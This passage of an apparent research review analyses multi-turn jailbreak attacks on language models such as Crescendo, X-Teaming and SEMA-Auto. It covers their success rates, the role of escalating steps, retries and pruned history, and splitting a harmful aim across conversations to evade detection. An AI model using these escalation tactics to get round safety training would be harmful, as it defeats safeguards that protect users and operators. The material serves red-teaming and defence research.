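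Adding the first message raised compliance by 64 percentage points for the second request and 83 for the third. This is more direct evidence for the effect of conversation history than anything in the ToxicChat study. However, it comes from one example on one model, and the first word of a reply is an imperfect sign of what follows.

The last row shows that the victim models behave differently. LLaMA-2 refused almost every time when the attacker identified the word again instead of calling it "it". Being explicit helped the attacker against DialoGPT, and most of the successes of ToxicChat, which escalates steadily, came only after toxic queries.

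Both kinds of model tend to continue a pattern. Russinovich and colleagues added increasingly angry sentences to a friendly text and found that LLaMA-2 became more likely to continue it with a swear word. They suggest that Crescendo works by building up enough related text to override the safety training. DialoGPT also continues hostile text with more hostility, but it has no safety training to override.

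It is less clear that the steps have to rise in order. Chen and colleagues compared rising with random order, but they trained a separate attacker for each, and the attackers' messages also differed in toxicity. Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test on seven older assistants, keeping the number of turns fixed and changing the order of the questions that led up to the harmful request. On Llama-3, rising order succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 48% for random order and 46% for repeated mild questions. Repeated mild questions worked exactly as well as rising order on two versions of Vicuna, and random order worked exactly as well on Mistral. Rising order never did worse than the alternatives, but with apparently only 50 requests per model, it clearly beat both only on Llama-3.

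### More turns or more tries?

A jailbreak conversation also gives the attacker several chances, which is the problem that made ToxicChat's results hard to interpret. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. But if an attacker made five separate attempts, each with a 35% chance, at least one would succeed with probability

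$$1-(1-0.35)^5 \approx 88\%.$$

Some requests are harder than others, so five real attempts would achieve less than this. They would probably still close much of the gap.

Crescendo's advantage over a single-turn attack narrowed with repeated attempts. Russinovich and colleagues compared it with a method that fills one very long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. On 50 tasks, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and the single-turn method in 37.0%. When each method had ten runs per task, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks and the single-turn method on 86%. Part of the narrowing is inevitable because neither rate can exceed 100%. The comparison also favours Crescendo because each of its runs can last ten rounds.

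Asking again isn't enough, however. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for harmful material and succeeded 12% of the time. Rephrasing the request after each refusal raised this to 18%, while gradual escalation reached 71%. But the rephrased requests were made in the same conversation, with the earlier refusals still in GPT-4o's context, and starting a new conversation each time might have worked better.

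Using multiple turns gave only a small advantage in *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained one AI agent to manipulate another. The peak success rate in training was 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with one turn and a larger token allowance. The single-turn attacker barely used the extra allowance, and its prompts settled at about 70 tokens. This comparison adjusts for the amount of text but not for the number of attempts. *MultiBreak* compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims and found that success rose with the number of turns. It used a separate generator for the single-turn prompts, so prompt quality may explain part of the difference.

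Many successes in multi-turn attacks also come too early for the conversation to have contributed. In *PsychJail* (2026), which used a trained attacker against four assistants, the median success came on the first turn. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports two successes in five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one in five with Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in the first round. Its only success through a change of approach came after a refusal, but the sample is tiny. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), by contrast, safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply, possibly because that is when its dialogues reach the harmful request.

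Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how many of the attacker's last messages were enough to reproduce a successful multi-turn attack. They removed the earliest messages and sent the rest in a new conversation, where the victim model wrote new replies. In attacks of three to five turns, a little over half the messages were enough on average. For two-turn attacks, the published averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases with one method and 64% with another.

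The attacker may still have needed the discarded messages to discover the later ones. Each shortened version is also another attempt, so if the victim's replies vary by chance, the measurement will underestimate how necessary the history was.

A long conversation history can hinder the attacker. Wei and colleagues gave attacks that had failed after five turns five more turns. With the X-Teaming method, continuing the failed conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six target models. Returning to the most promising point and keeping only the messages needed to reach it raised the rate by 17.4 points, although finding those messages required extra queries. On GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models tested, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 22.0% with the full history and to 33.9% with the shortened one.

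The number of attempts also affects comparisons between multi-turn methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first tested five of them under roughly their original conditions, with up to 50 messages to the target model. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming succeeded 56.6% of the time and Crescendo 24.1%. When attacks were limited to ten messages and three language-model judges had to agree, the rates were 25.2% and 18.3%. Most of X-Teaming's lead therefore came from a higher message limit and a more lenient definition of success.

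Multi-turn attacks still work on recent assistants. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that reads the victim's replies and decides when it has succeeded. With one conversation per request and only the final reply counted, its average success rate was 59.6% across GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The average doesn't show how well each assistant resisted. The researchers had to train the attacker separately against each one, because an attacker trained only on a small Llama model couldn't break them.

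### Checking messages and checking conversations

Chen and colleagues warned that a safety test can miss messages that contribute to a toxic conversation if it sends each query separately. Dinan and colleagues had already found in 2019 that a classifier detected context-dependent insults better when it also read the earlier messages. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a jailbreak detector also has to consider the dialogue history, because an attacker can split a harmful aim across several turns.

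The problem is worse for jailbreaks because their results can also be split across replies. An insult is usually complete in one reply, so a filter on individual replies can catch it, as ParlAI's classifier did with most of ToxicChat's successes. But an attacker can combine several harmless-looking answers into something dangerous. Li and colleagues describe attacks that gather the pieces in separate conversations, so even an operator who read each conversation in full would have to link them to see the aim.

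### Who cites whom

These similarities don't show that the jailbreak researchers built on the chatbot studies. None of the 36 references in the Crescendo paper is to work by Chen, Si or Mehrabi and their colleagues. Russinovich and colleagues compare their small steps to the "foot-in-the-door" technique from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. *MT-JailBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't cite the trigger studies either. The 2025 survey *Beyond Single-Turn* lists Crescendo and adversarial prompt search among the foundations of conversational jailbreaks, but no attack on DialoGPT or BlenderBot. Other jailbreak papers may cite the chatbot work, and researchers can absorb an idea without citing its source.

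These attacks have a documented link to automated red teaming, which need not involve several turns. *ASTPrompter* (2024) cites Si and colleagues and looks for unsafe prompts with low perplexity, much as UAT-LM did. It also cites *Gradient-based language model red teaming* (2024), which shares a co-author, Ahmad Beirami, with Mehrabi and colleagues' study of imperceptible triggers.

Using a classifier as a reward also has a documented history. Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker using a classifier trained on Xu and colleagues' chatbot dialogues. *RICoTA* (2025), a later red-teaming study, credits Perez and colleagues with using a toxicity classifier to automate the generation of test cases. Feng and colleagues also reward their attacker based on an automatic score of the victim's reply, with GPT-4.1 as the scorer. The general method is the same, but that alone doesn't show where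 they got it. They can't have taken it from ToxicChat, which received no reward for toxic replies.

### Were the early attacks precursors?

The best argument against calling these attacks precursors to multi-turn jailbreaks is that plain DialoGPT and BlenderBot had no refusals for an attacker to overcome. Refusals change the attacker's task. ToxicChat could become abusive, while Crescendo has to avoid stating its aim, detect refusals, and remove the refused message from the conversation before trying another. ToxicChat has no equivalent of that last step.

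Some of the early chatbots did have defences. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers talked to chatbots with safety layers, including a version of BlenderBot that had learned to change the subject when a conversation became offensive. This was a crude form of refusal, and people still got unacceptable replies from that version. These conversations resemble later human jailbreaks more closely than ToxicChat's do, because the crowdworkers had a goal and could adapt to each reply.

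The word "precursor" can be defended on the grounds that later researchers used the same method on a different victim. An attacking model talks to a victim, a judge scores the replies, and researchers can replace any of the three. Si and colleagues made a similar point about their own attack, writing that a better toxicity detector could be plugged in without changing the attack's nature. There is some evidence that later researchers got automated red teaming and training with a classifier's scores from the earlier work. For conversations that escalate in small steps, though, the Crescendo paper's references and appeal to psychology point more toward independent invention.
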